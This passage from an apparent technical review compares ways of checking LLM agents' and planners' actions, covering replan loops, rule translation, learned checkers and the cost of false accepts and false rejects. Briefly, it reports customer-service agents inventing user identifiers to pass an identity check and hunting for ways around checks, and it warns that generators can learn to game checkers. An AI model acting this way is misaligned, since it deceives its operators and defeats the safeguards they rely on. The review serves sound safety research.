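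The two studies also differ in what a bare rejection could mean. Every problem that Stechly and colleagues posed had a solution, and the loop kept prompting the model until it found one or the rounds ran out. VIRF's planner could refuse a task, and for some tasks refusal was correct, so "the plan is invalid" could mean either that the plan was bad or that nobody should carry out the task. Bare rejections raised wrongful refusals by 12.8 percentage points and lowered completed tasks by 13.9. These are shares of different sets of tasks, but they suggest that the planner lost most of the tasks by refusing them. A message such as "this plan is unsafe, but the task may still be possible" might recover many of them without a causal explanation, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

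Newer models may also make better use of messages than GPT-4 did. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to five rounds of detailed feedback on the same two kinds of block-stacking problem. With disguised names, GPT-4o rose from 0% to only 3.8% and Claude 3.5 from 0% to 4%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, rose from 43.3% to 65.5%. The team did not test bare rejections, so some or all of that gain may have come from the extra attempts.

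*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) did compare the two kinds of message, but during training. In one version, a checker only marked each action as valid or invalid, and in the other it also identified which precondition had failed. The trained models then wrote plans without any feedback.

| Model and task | Trained with valid/invalid only | Trained with explanations |
|---|---|---|
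| Llama-3, blocks | 89% | 94% |
| Llama-3, disguised blocks | 49% | 64% |
| Llama-3, deliveries | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-4, blocks | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-4, disguised blocks | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-4, deliveries | 69% | 78% |

Explanations helped in every row, most of all with disguised names, where Stechly and colleagues had found no benefit. This is probably because training changes the model's weights, so the model can learn what "succumb" requires over many examples, whereas a message in a prompt has to work immediately. This study doesn't overturn the earlier result, because its purpose was different. Neither does Zhang and colleagues' study, which had no bare rejections for comparison.

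Together, the experiments support giving the generator a detailed message when the rules use familiar concepts and a violation can be fixed locally. When neither is true, a designer may do better to use the same computing time for new attempts.

### Repairing only the part that failed

A rejected plan often contains many steps that were fine. A loop that regenerates the whole plan repeats the work of producing them and may introduce new errors into them.

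*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for household robots that regenerates as little as it can. It uses small open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. A language model first divides a task into two to five sub-goals, such as fetching a potato from the fridge, and then writes the steps for each. A checker of about 250 lines of code compares each step with a simple record of what the robot has found, holds and has opened. If a step requires picking up an object the robot has not yet found, the checker returns the step with that reason.

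When a step fails during execution, SAGE proceeds as follows:

1. The program replays the completed steps in its record to work out the current state. This doesn't require a language model.
2. It finds the sub-goal that contains the failed step.
3. The model rewrites the rest of that sub-goal, using the reason for the failure.
4. The checker tests the new steps, and the model revises them once if they fail.
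5. The program attaches the remaining sub-goals unchanged.

Bui and colleagues caused one failure in the middle of each task and counted the calls to the language model. SAGE needed an average of 1.18 calls per recovery, while three planners that replan everything needed between 2.87 and 3.71. A SAGE repair takes one or two calls, so this average means that about 18% of repairs needed a second call. On longer tasks with two or three goals, the other planners used up to 3.3 times as many calls as SAGE.

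All the methods recovered from every failure, which makes it fair to compare the resources they used but also means the failures were easy to repair. The test can't show whether local repair would work as well when the cause of a failure lies in an earlier sub-goal.

The saving applies only to recovery. SAGE uses about seven times as many tokens as a planner that writes the whole plan in one call, because it makes separate calls to divide the task into sub-goals, plan each sub-goal and make corrections. If each replan used as many tokens as the original plan, the simple planner would have to fail six times in one task to use as many tokens as SAGE's first plan. However, SAGE's total is similar to that of the planner that used the most tokens among those it was compared with, which also works with sub-goals.

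Following the rules also did not make the plans more correct on an outside benchmark. A plan can follow a rule, such as opening the fridge before reaching inside, and still bring back the wrong vegetable. The team ran SAGE with and without its checker on 305 tasks from a version of VirtualHome that another group scores with its own model of the world. The checker reduced unnecessary steps for every model. It made the plans of the two smallest models about 3.6 percentage points more likely to run, and those of a 14-billion-weight model 1.5 points less likely. The share of plans that achieved the goal did not change.

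### Choosing what to redo

Local repair works when the cause of a failure lies in the part that the system regenerates. If the plan for the two tickets with a joint limit of 300 euros treats each ticket as a sub-goal, the violation appears at the second one. A loop that rewrites only that sub-goal can fail every time, even though the assistant hasn't bought either ticket and a cheaper first one would solve the problem.

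Replanning the whole trip avoids this problem but may also replace a hotel that was fine. The elevator program VT was more precise and returned to a decision that had contributed to the violation. A modern loop could use the chain of facts to find such a decision. In the ticket example, the chain contains both fares, so the system should keep the hotel and allow either ticket to change. In the microwave example, it contains the pot, so the planner has to go back to step 1.

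Keeping the later steps is also risky. Suppose the assistant has to replace a full hotel, and the plan later books an airport bus that stops outside the old one. The new hotel may meet every rule for hotels but make the bus useless. SAGE's published repair procedure tests the rewritten steps but not the later sub-goals that it attaches to them. If the checker also runs before each action, as Bui and colleagues recommend, it can still catch a broken precondition, but perhaps only after the assistant has paid for the hotel. Testing the complete repaired plan before continuing would avoid this, and SAGE's checker takes only about 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

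### Repairs that break another rule

A generator can correct one violation and cause another. For example, it might replace flight A with B to meet the fare rule, then return to A when B is rejected for arriving too late, because A arrives at 09:00. VT's engineers looked for the same kind of loop among their stored fixes.

If the generator follows only the most recent message and does not remember rejected flights, the original four-flight example takes 3.3 proposals on average, with no upper limit on the number. After A is rejected, the generator picks B 60% of the time, and after B is rejected, it returns to A 71% of the time. If it keeps both messages, it can only pick C or D. Each rejection should therefore repeat the rules from earlier rounds and add the one the latest proposal broke.

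Zhang and colleagues measured a related problem by comparing a loop that stopped at the first working plan with one that continued until it found the shortest possible plan or used up its five rounds.

| When the loop stops | Problems with a working plan | Problems with the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| At the first working plan | 71.3% | 50.7% |
| At the shortest plan | 63.2% | 54.7% |

Asking for improvements produced more of the shortest plans but broke some working ones, because removing a step could leave a precondition elsewhere unmet. If the system saves each plan that passes the checker and returns the best one when the rounds run out, further attempts can't make the result worse.

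Saving accepted plans doesn't help if the loop has never found one, but the program can still watch for repeated failures. If the plans keep alternating between breaking one rule and breaking another, more messages about either rule are unlikely to help. The program can then give both rules to a constraint solver, provided that somebody has listed the options in a form the solver can search.

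## When the checker is wrong

A checker that tests every proposal can still release a harmful action. Its written rule may not match what its author meant, as when the travel assistant's R1 omits the suitcase charge. Its facts about the world may be wrong, as with the outdated price list. Its test may also only approximate the rule. For example, a language model that judges from a screenshot whether a flight is too expensive can misread a correct price and misapply a correct rule.

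Suppose the rule, the facts and the test are each right for 95% of proposals. At least one of them is then wrong for between 5% of proposals (if all three always fail together) and 15% (if no two ever do). A perfect test would lower the maximum only to 10%, because the rule or the facts could still be wrong. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bound to combine the guarantees of separate safety layers, because it holds whether or not the failures are independent.

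### Where the rules come from

An engineer who writes a rule by hand usually knows what it is for but has to foresee the cases. A language model can instead translate a policy document into rules, which is faster but adds a step where the meaning can change. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system that tries to control this step:

1. A language model reads the policy and a description of the agent. It writes a short program that allows or denies an action, and a separate list of conditions that the program must satisfy.
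2. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous. If nobody is there to answer, it adopts the most plausible reading.
3. The model writes test cases and corrects the program until it passes them.
4. A program verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies the conditions. If the proof fails, the model gets the counterexample and revises its work.
5. When the agent is running, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the agent's text, and the finished program decides.

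The team tested VeriGuard on two sets of access rules. One covers which hospital staff may read which patient records, and the other covers what each user may do on websites. Two earlier systems, GuardAgent and AGrail, also use language models. GuardAgent turns rules into code with the help of functions people wrote for the purpose, and AGrail has a language model check each action against a growing memory of policies.

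| Checker | Hospital records: correct decisions | Websites: correct decisions | Websites: forbidden actions stopped | Websites: share of blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded rules | 81.0% | 77.5% | 58% | 95% |
| GuardAgent (GPT-4) | 98.7% | 90.0% | 80% | 100% |
| AGrail (GPT-4o) | 97.8% | 98.4% | 98% | 99% |
| VeriGuard (GPT-4o) | 100% | 95.1% | 99% | 91% |
| VeriGuard (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 100% | 97.2% | 99% | 95% |

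The hand-coded rules did worst, but this is not a controlled comparison, because Miculicich and colleagues took the figures for the other systems from earlier papers. Hand-written rules also don't always do worse, since VIRF's did better than the rules drafted from documents. AGrail beat VeriGuard on the website rules, although it uses no proofs.

The proof in step 4 checks only that the program meets the conditions. A language model wrote both from the same text, so both can contain the same mistake. If a traveller says "keep the trip under 300 euros" and means the suitcase too, the model may write a program and a condition that both compare only the fare with 300. The proof then succeeds even though the suitcase is left out. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user confirming that the conditions express what they want. In a separate test, attackers tried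 to trick agents into harmful actions. This test can't show how much the proof contributes, because the share of successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the team added it.

### How often translations change the meaning

Direct measurements of translation are much less encouraging. Dantas and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models turn descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem, so about three quarters of those that would pass a syntax check were wrong. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. A verifier that uses a wrong translation can correctly report that a plan satisfies the translated rules even though the plan breaks the intended rule.

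These figures come from one benchmark and an old model, and the survey gives them its lowest certainty rating. Newer models probably do better. In another study the survey covers, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 96.3% at judging whether plans met their specifications. But nobody had checked whether the formal models it generated in the process meant the same as the original plans, so this result doesn't settle the question.

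VeriGuard's 100% and Planetarium's 24.8% also measure different things. Planetarium requires the whole translation to be equivalent to the correct one, while VeriGuard's tests check only the decisions. A wrong rule can produce the right decision in every case a test includes. For example, a limit of "below 305 euros" would give the same answers as R1 for all four flights.

A missing pair of brackets can change the meaning of a rule. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) pairs the English rule "Yield to pedestrian" with a formula in temporal logic. The intended meaning is presumably "always (if a pedestrian is in view, do not drive at the next step)". The printed formula has no brackets, so by the usual conventions "always" applies only to the pedestrian being in view. The formula therefore means that if a pedestrian is in view at every moment, the robot must not drive at the second step.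 A robot could drive straight at a pedestrian who later walks away and still satisfy it. The missing brackets may be only a shortcut in the printed text, but software would accept either version without reporting an error.

Some interactive tools reduce errors in translating requirements into formulas by asking the user about ambiguous requirements, and other tools split a long requirement into simpler parts. According to Dantas and colleagues, no study of open-ended tasks has brought the share of translations with the wrong meaning below 10%. A practical safeguard is to show the rule's author some of the decisions the formula leads to, instead of the formula itself. A traveller who can't read temporal logic can still say whether a 290-euro flight with a 25-euro suitcase should pass.

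Rules can also come from records of past actions. If a program finds no fare above 400 euros in 300 company bookings, it might propose 400 as the limit. But if 1% of legitimate trips cost more than that, there is about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that 300 bookings include none of them. The new rule would then reject legitimate trips. The recorded actions may also have broken the policy. If staff routinely skipped a required approval, a program that learned its rules from their bookings would not require it.

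### Facts the checker doesn't have

Suppose the household robot plans to heat its soup in the glass bowl, but its camera has missed a metal spoon in the soup. The checker's record lists a glass bowl, some soup and a microwave. The checker applies the planned action to the record, searches for metal inside a running microwave, finds none and accepts the plan. Its rule is right and its reasoning is valid, but the robot microwaves the spoon because the record omits it.

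The mistake is to treat whatever is missing from the record as absent from the world. VIRF can ask the user about a missing property, but nothing prompts it to ask about a spoon it has never recorded. Replanning doesn't help either, because the checker tests each new plan against the same record. A second look with the camera might help. If the camera misses one spoon in ten and the two looks are independent, both will miss the spoon one time in a hundred. But both will always miss a spoon that is under the surface.

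Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover everything, because the facts arrive at different stages. In their example, a care robot has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before it sets off, a program can test the plan against the policy on privacy and rest periods. Detecting that staff have closed Room 15 for a clinical procedure requires current information about the building, and detecting that the robot is moving too fast requires measurements during the trip. The check on the state of the building returns a yes or no, but it relies on an estimate of that state, so its answer is no more certain than the estimate. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but the argument is a good reason to check again whenever new facts arrive.

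Software agents have the same problem with web pages and files. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a cookie banner that covers a page. The agent's click on the email field has no effect, and every later step works on a page that hasn't changed. Some of their own checks after the event also had trouble with facts. One judge marked three successful tasks as failures, in two cases because it read outdated values from saved files. Another judge relied on screenshots to find the step where a task went wrong. It failed on all six tasks where the error happened inside a script and never appeared on the screen.

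A checker is even less reliable when it gets its facts from the generator. VeriGuard's instructions to the model that extracts facts include a sample request to email two people, one identified by address and the other only by name. The sample answer gives an email address for both. The checker would then apply a rule against emailing people outside the company to an address that the model had guessed. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which customer-service agents invented user identifiers to get past an identity check. Of the seven enforcement and verification systems that the survey compares on this point, six don't address credentials and one does so only partly. As with fares, the checker should look up the identifier in the company's database and confirm that it belongs to the customer in the conversation.

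### Learned checkers

Some rules have no exact test. "Yield to pedestrians" is clear to a driver, but a program needs a formal version, which takes an expert to write. Engineers can instead use a learned checker, a neural network that predicts whether a proposal meets the rule. It accepts rules written in English, but it isn't sound, because any of its predictions may be wrong.

RepV is a learned checker for robot plans. A language model reads a plan and an English rule, decides whether the plan complies and explains why. A small second network turns the plan and the explanation into ten numbers and uses them to predict whether the verdict would match that of a model checker, a conventional program that tests a plan exactly against a formal rule. If it predicts a mismatch, RepV reverses the verdict. The second network learned from 400 plans that a model checker had labelled.

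In one case, the language model classified a driving plan as breaking a rule about pedestrians. RepV estimated a 97.1% probability that this classification was wrong, and the model checker confirmed that the plan complied. RepV's accuracy was at least 95% on driving tasks like those in its training data, and at least 90% with a legged robot and a drone.

Each of these tests covered 40 plans and five rules, or 200 decisions, so an accuracy of 90% means 20 errors. Accuracy doesn't show how many of those were false accepts and how many were false rejects. If 100 of the decisions involved a broken rule, and all 20 errors were false accepts, the checker would miss a fifth of the violations. The stated probabilities also assume that new plans resemble the ones the team used for calibration. That assumption is doubtful for a new kind of robot, where a user would most want to know how far to trust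 the checker.

Where a formal rule exists, the exact test is safer and faster. The model checker took less than 0.1 seconds per plan, while RepV took about 2.5 seconds. RepV is useful for rules that nobody has formalised, but then there is no exact verdict to check its answers against.

### One number for two kinds of error

Many learned checkers produce a probability, and the designer decides how high it must be before the system blocks an action. Suh and colleagues built one for programs that repeat office tasks on a computer. Before each action that changes something, a model that reads both images and text receives the task, the action and the current screen, and assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the action should run now. The system divides the probability of "no" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and blocks the action if the result reaches a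 threshold. For example, if "no" has 0.72, "yes" has 0.18 and other words share the rest, the result is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80.

Suppose a checker of this kind gives flight A 0.90, B 0.60, C 0.70 and D 0.10. C and D are the legal ones.

| Threshold | Flights blocked | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | A, B | none |
| 0.78 | A | B | none |
| 0.65 | A, C | B | C |
| 0.50 | A, B, C | none | C |

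Lowering the threshold stops more flights, both illegal and legal. The checker rates the legal flight C as more suspicious than the illegal flight B, so no threshold can classify all four flights correctly, and only a better checker could fix that.

Suh and colleagues choose the threshold by first running the checker without letting it block anything. They then pick the lowest threshold that would have interrupted no more than a chosen share of the successful runs. This method counts every action in a successful run as correct, so it can't detect an action that did harm without making the task fail. The system also allows an action if the model outputs neither "yes" nor "no".

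The team tested two open models at a threshold of 0.78. To get actions that should be blocked, it ran working programs from unexpected starting points, such as with a document closed when it should have been open. This produced 24 bad actions.

| Checking model | Correct runs wrongly interrupted | Bad actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0% | 6 of 24 (25%) |

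With only 24 cases, the true rates in the last column could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 87% for the first model and from 10% to 47% for the second. The two columns also use different units, whole runs in the first and single actions in the second. If a run has ten guarded actions and the errors are independent, an interruption rate of 8.4% per run means the checker wrongly blocks about 0.9% of correct actions.

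A checker also needs context to judge an action. It will treat closing an application as destructive unless its input shows that a later step will edit the file. In one set of programs, almost none of the guarded actions had a comment explaining their purpose, so the team had another language model write the comments. A plausible explanation of a bad action can mislead a checker that relies on these comments.

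### False accepts over repeated attempts

A reject-and-replan loop gives a fallible checker several chances to make a mistake. Let g be the share of proposals that are good and f the share of bad proposals that the checker passes, and suppose that it passes every good one. Each attempt releases a good action with probability g, releases a bad one with probability (1 − g)f, and otherwise ends in a rejection, with probability r = (1 − g)(1 − f). The loop reaches its second attempt with probability r, its third with r², and so on. The chance that it releases a bad action within N attempts is therefore

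(1 − g)f × (1 + r + … + r^(N−1)) = (1 − g)f × (1 − r^N)/(1 − r).

With 20% good proposals and a checker that passes 5% of the bad ones, (1 − g)f is 0.04 and r is 0.76.

| Attempts allowed | Good action released | Bad action released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0% | 76% |
| 3 | 47% | 9.4% | 44% |
| 10 | 78% | 15.6% | 6% |
| No limit | 83% | 16.7% | 0% |

In every row, one in six released actions is bad. Allowing more attempts doesn't change that share, but it turns refusals into releases, so the chance of a bad release rises. A better generator greatly reduces that chance. If 80% of proposals are good and the checker stays the same, it is 1% with one attempt and 1.2% with no limit on attempts.

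False rejects make this worse. If the checker also rejects half of the good proposals, each attempt releases a good action with probability 0.10 instead of 0.20, and the share of bad actions among those released rises from 16.7% to 28.6% (0.04/0.14). Making a checker stricter therefore increases safety only if it stops a larger share of bad proposals than of good ones.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that g and f stay the same. Real loops break these assumptions in ways that can make the results better or worse than the formula predicts. Repeating a bad proposal does no harm if an exact checker has already rejected it, because the checker will reject it again. A learned checker whose answers are partly random may accept it on a later attempt. Rejection messages can raise the share of good proposals, but they can also steer the generator towards bad proposals that pass,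 such as one with a false fare.

Calling the checker twice on each proposal helps only if its errors differ between calls. If both calls must accept a proposal, a false-accept rate of 5% falls to 0.25% when their errors are independent, but stays at 5% when the checker repeats every mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) includes the correlation between these errors in its model of how to divide computing time between generating and checking.

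### When more attempts do harm

Requests also differ in difficulty, which matters most when no good option exists. If C and D have sold out, every proposal is bad. A checker that passes 5% of bad proposals then has a 40% chance of passing one within ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10), and it will eventually pass one if attempts are unlimited.

Suppose half of all requests are impossible and the other half are easy, meaning that each proposal has a 50% chance of being good. If the checker accepts the first proposal, it has a 13% chance of being bad. If the checker rejects nine and accepts the tenth, the chance is 98%, because nearly all the requests still open by then are impossible. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics. When experts re-examined solutions that an automatic checker had accepted, the share of wrong solutions rose with the number of attempts the problem had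 needed. Language models that judged the same solutions underestimated the errors.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming problems. They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's usual tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to find false accepts. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The formula predicts this pattern of errors even if the checker catches the same share of every model's bad programs, because a weak model submits more of them. The models tested are now old, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found the same pattern on three sets of programming problems.

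The team also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a correct program earns one point and a false accept loses some number of points. The best limit was often below ten, even when computing time was not counted, and it could be zero when the penalty for a false accept was large.

The mixture of easy and impossible requests shows why there is a best limit. If a false accept costs one point, attempt k changes the expected score by

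0.2375 × 0.475^(k−1) − 0.025 × 0.95^(k−1).

The first term comes from the easy requests, which the loop soon settles, and the second comes from the impossible ones, which remain unresolved. The total is positive through the fourth attempt and negative after that, so the loop should stop after four. If a false accept loses four points, a second attempt adds nothing. A loop that books flights should probably stop early for the same reason.

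None of this applies to a checker that never passes a bad proposal. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls perfect, general checkers a rare exception and notes that most checkers test a stand-in for correctness, such as a finite set of test cases. Comparing a fare with 300 euros is exact, but it is also a stand-in for checking whether the trip costs what the traveller wants to spend. If one in 20 over-budget trips passes because the fare leaves out a suitcase charge, f is 5% even though the checker compares every fare correctly.

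Training a generator against a checker can make the problem worse, because the generator may learn to pass the test without fulfilling its purpose. Stroebl and colleagues warn of this, and the 2026 results in mathematics give reason to take the warning seriously. Accepted answers are least reliable on the hardest problems, where a model has the most to learn.

### What false rejects cost

A checker that blocks everything has no false accepts, so designers also have to measure how much legitimate work it blocks. In the attack test, Miculicich and colleagues compared VeriGuard with a language model that got the same policy and judged each action directly. Both stopped every attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40% under the simpler guard, because VeriGuard identified the harmful part of the agents' behavior more precisely.

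The response to a violation mattered just as much. The team kept the rules the same and varied only what happened after a violation.

| Response | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 45% |
| Tell the agent, without blocking | 12% | 62% |
| Tell the agent and block the call | 0% | 63% |

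Agents can fail to finish most tasks even when the checker blocks the right actions. In the experiment with invented identifiers, the checker stopped up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They kept looking for ways around the check instead of finding a permitted solution. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and give the evidence their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study of two fairly small open models. They also describe Agent-C, which masks forbidden tool calls as the model writes, so that the model produces a permitted call instead. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and useful task results from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcement therefore doesn't have to reduce the amount of work done, at least when a capable model has a permitted alternative.

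The designers of these systems disagree about which error is worse. Miculicich and colleagues argue that a security system should above all stop every violation, even if it blocks some legitimate actions. Suh and colleagues argue that wrongly blocking an action is worse than wrongly allowing one, because people who automate a routine task expect it to run without interruption. Their argument applies only if separate safeguards protect irreversible actions such as payments.

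Both positions follow from the same calculation with different costs. Suppose an action is bad with probability p, a false accept costs H and a false reject costs W. Blocking is better when pH > (1 − p)W, that is, when p > W/(H + W). If an interruption costs 2 euros of somebody's time and a misplaced click costs 3 euros to repair, the system should block only when p exceeds 40%. If the action is an irreversible 1,000-euro payment and an interruption still costs 2 euros, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. A single threshold for all actions will therefore be too strict for clicks or too lax for payments. The calculation also needs the true probability that the action is bad, which may differ from the probability a model assigns to the word "no".

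Blocks are also less credible when real problems are rare. If ten of 1,000 runs each contained one bad action, the stricter of the two Qwen models would catch seven or eight of them and, at its worst rate, wrongly interrupt about 248 of the other runs. Only about 3% of its interruptions would be justified. The more lenient model would catch three bad actions and wrongly interrupt up to 83 runs, so the percentage would be about the same.

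Someone who gets 30 false alarms for every real one has a good reason to ignore them or switch the checker off. If two thirds of the stricter model's users ignored its alarms or switched it off, and everyone kept using the lenient one, the stricter model would stop 25% of all bad actions and the lenient one 29%. Designers who want people to leave a strict checker on can reserve it for the few actions that can't be undone, where an unnecessary question does little harm compared with a mistake.

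## Experiments that compare the designs on the same tasks

Most of the figures so far come from tests of a single design on tasks that its developers chose. They don't show whether a mask would have outperformed a reject-and-replan loop, or whether a plain rule program would have outperformed both. A better test keeps the task the same and changes only how the rules are enforced.

### One set of rules in three places

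Oswald and colleagues ran such a test with their verifier, enforcer and learner. An agent in a simulated maze has to find a key inside a closed box, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a ball in the next room. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells and gets no reward until it finishes. The rules define when it can pick up, open or drop something. The researchers trained every version for ten million steps with the same learning method.

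The team also tested the three placements on taxi trips through a map of real New York streets. The figures after ± give the spread between runs.

| Where the rules act | Maze: tasks completed | Taxi: trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 88.8% ± 6.1 | not tested |
| Only when the trained agent acts (verifier) | 90.0% ± 8.4 | 70.8% ± 2.2 |
| During training and afterwards (enforcer) | 98.2% ± 0.3 | 68.4% ± 4.4 |
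| Inside the network, which learns them (learner) | 93.8% ± 7.3 | 64.0% ± 2.1 |

In the maze, only the enforcer clearly did better than no rules. The verifier's gain of 1.2 points is much smaller than the spread, so it could easily be chance. The learner's gain of 5 points is also smaller than its spread, and it comes without a guarantee.

The enforcer probably did well because it made learning easier. Besides blocking illegal actions, it carries out actions such as picking up the key when the rules permit them, so the agent only has to learn where to go. When exactly one such action is legal, the verifier also carries it out, but the verifier starts after training and can't take the agent to places the agent never learned to reach. Neither asks the agent for another proposal, so the experiment doesn't test a reject-and-replan loop. The experiment also has no version that only blocks illegal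 actions, and it reports completed tasks, not violations.

The taxi results are a reason not to prefer enforcement during training in every case. The verifier came first, though its lead over the enforcer is within the spread. The learner came last despite six times as much training. On a third task, in which a robot arm moves a block, every version succeeded about 97% of the time. The enforcer and learner reached that rate after roughly 100,000 steps instead of 250,000.

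### Masking, replacing and projecting

Krasowski and colleagues compared three methods of preventing unsafe actions: masking, projection onto the nearest safe action, and replacement with a random safe one. They tested them on balancing a pendulum and on steadying a simulated drone against random disturbances. All three methods used the same set of safe states. From each of these states, at least one action keeps the machine safe under any disturbance within set bounds. The team repeated every test with ten random seeds and five learning algorithms, although not every algorithm suits every method.

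None of the three methods allowed a violation, even during training. The unprotected agents still committed violations after their training had levelled off. On the drone task, random replacement earned more reward on average than masking or projection and intervened less often. This is surprising because projection stays closer to the agent's original action. One possible reason is that the nearest safe action leaves the drone at the edge of the safe region, where the next action is likely to need correcting too, while a random safe action may take it further inside.

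Agents did better still when the team subtracted some reward each time the safety program intervened. They needed fewer interventions and earned more than the average unprotected agent. Hard and soft enforcement can therefore work well together, because the safety program blocks violations while the agent learns from the penalty not to propose them.

The ranking of the three methods is less certain. Both tasks are small, with two and six state variables. The same paper's survey describes a driving study in which agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another, agents with a mask reached their goals less often, perhaps because they had only three actions to choose from. Safe sets also take a lot of computation for complicated machines, and one well-known method for calculating them is impractical above four state variables.

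### A model that writes its own checker

The checkers in these experiments came from engineers. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had a language model write them instead. Their starting point was a chess competition in which 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, were due to illegal moves. They gave the same model 145 text games, including chess and Sudoku, and removed any lists of available moves from the game descriptions. For each game, the procedure was as follows:

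1. The model writes two functions, one that proposes moves and one that judges whether a move is legal.
2. The code plays in ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops at the first illegal move.
3. The model receives up to five of the failures and revises the code. If the checker accepted an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If the checker correctly rejected the move, it revises only the one that proposes moves.
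4. The cycle ends when every move is legal or the time runs out.

It took 14.5 revisions on average, and 64 for chess. In new test runs, with 10,000 moves per game, every move was legal in all 145 games. If moves are independent, the true rate of illegal moves for any one game is probably below 0.03%.

This test can't detect false rejects. A chess checker that wrongly forbade castling would still get a perfect score, because all the moves it still allowed would be legal. The training procedure wouldn't correct this error either, since it revises the checker only after a false accept.

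The team then used the checkers in a reject-and-replan loop. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed a move, and if the checker rejected it, the model tried again with a warning in its prompt. In another experiment, the model wrote a complete program to play each game, and the programs ran without a language model.

| Player | Average reward in 16 one-player games |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |
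| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2 with long reasoning | 0.844 |
| Program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |

With its checker, the small model also won 56% of its two-player games against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

### What the winning program shows

A plain rule program had the highest average, but the comparison with the loop isn't quite fair. The team selected the loop's checkers only for legality, but selected the playing programs for both legality and reward, over an average of 89 revisions. The program's lead over GPT-5.2 with long reasoning is also small. The program did better in three games, GPT-5.2 did better in five, and they tied in eight. GPT-5.2 played each game only five times. Testing the two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640, while running the program cost almost nothing.

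The result weakens the usual objection to rule programs, that an author has to foresee every case. When the code made an illegal move during a game, the simulator reported it and the model revised the code. XCON's engineers had to wait for complaints from a factory to learn about similar errors.

Using a language model once to write the program, then running the program without the model, makes sense in a closed world, where the rules are fixed, the program can get all the facts it needs, and mistakes during practice do no harm. Booking flights only partly fits this description. An engineer could simulate fares and arrival times, but not every request a traveller might type. Even among the games, the team wrote complete programs only for one-player ones, because a good two-player program also has to reason about an opponent.

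Code written by a model doesn't always do so well. In *VerAct*, Nguyen reports 28,080 test episodes with four language models. A design in which the model makes proposals and a symbolic program checks their safety succeeded without a violation in 80.1% of them. Guardrails made of generated code did so in only 15.4%. *VerAct* and *AutoHarness* use different tasks, so the contrast between their results proves little, but feedback may explain part of it. Lou and colleagues' checkers had failed against a real game many times before the test, which provided feedback that isn't available when code is written once from a description.

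*VerAct* also tested language models as checkers of their own actions, which lowered performance by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the errors and arithmetic for 33.5%. A short program gets both right every time if its inputs are correct, so a language model is a poor choice for these checks.

### Rules alone, a model alone and both together

Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of the three basic designs in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*. They tested a symbolic planner, a language model (GPT-4o) and a combination of the two on a four-legged robot with an arm.

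In the combined system, the language model first translates the request into a formal goal, and the symbolic planner searches for a complete plan. If the planner finds none, the language model suggests the next action, and the planner looks for the shortest sequence of steps that would make that action legal. For example, if the model suggests putting an apple in a container and the robot isn't holding the apple, the planner adds the steps for fetching it. The planner repairs the suggestion instead of rejecting it, much as XCON added missing parts, so the model doesn't have to suggest a replacement.

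The table also includes a version that checks and repairs the model's actions but never searches for a complete plan. ALFWorld is the simulated household from the masking experiment. The team created the harder household tasks, such as cooking an egg without a "cook" action.

| Planner | Real robot, 10 tasks | ALFWorld, 134 tasks | Harder household tasks, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planner alone | 3 | not tested | not tested |
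| Language model alone | 5 | 62% | 5 |
| Language model with repairs | 7 | 97% | 12 |
| Full combination | 10 | 98.5% | 15 |

The symbolic planner failed on requests that didn't fit its language. In one task, a person knew where a bag was but wanted a drink before handing it over, which no planner could have predicted. Another task was to pick up two objects and set them down again, which is probably hard to express as a goal because the world can end up in the same state it started in.

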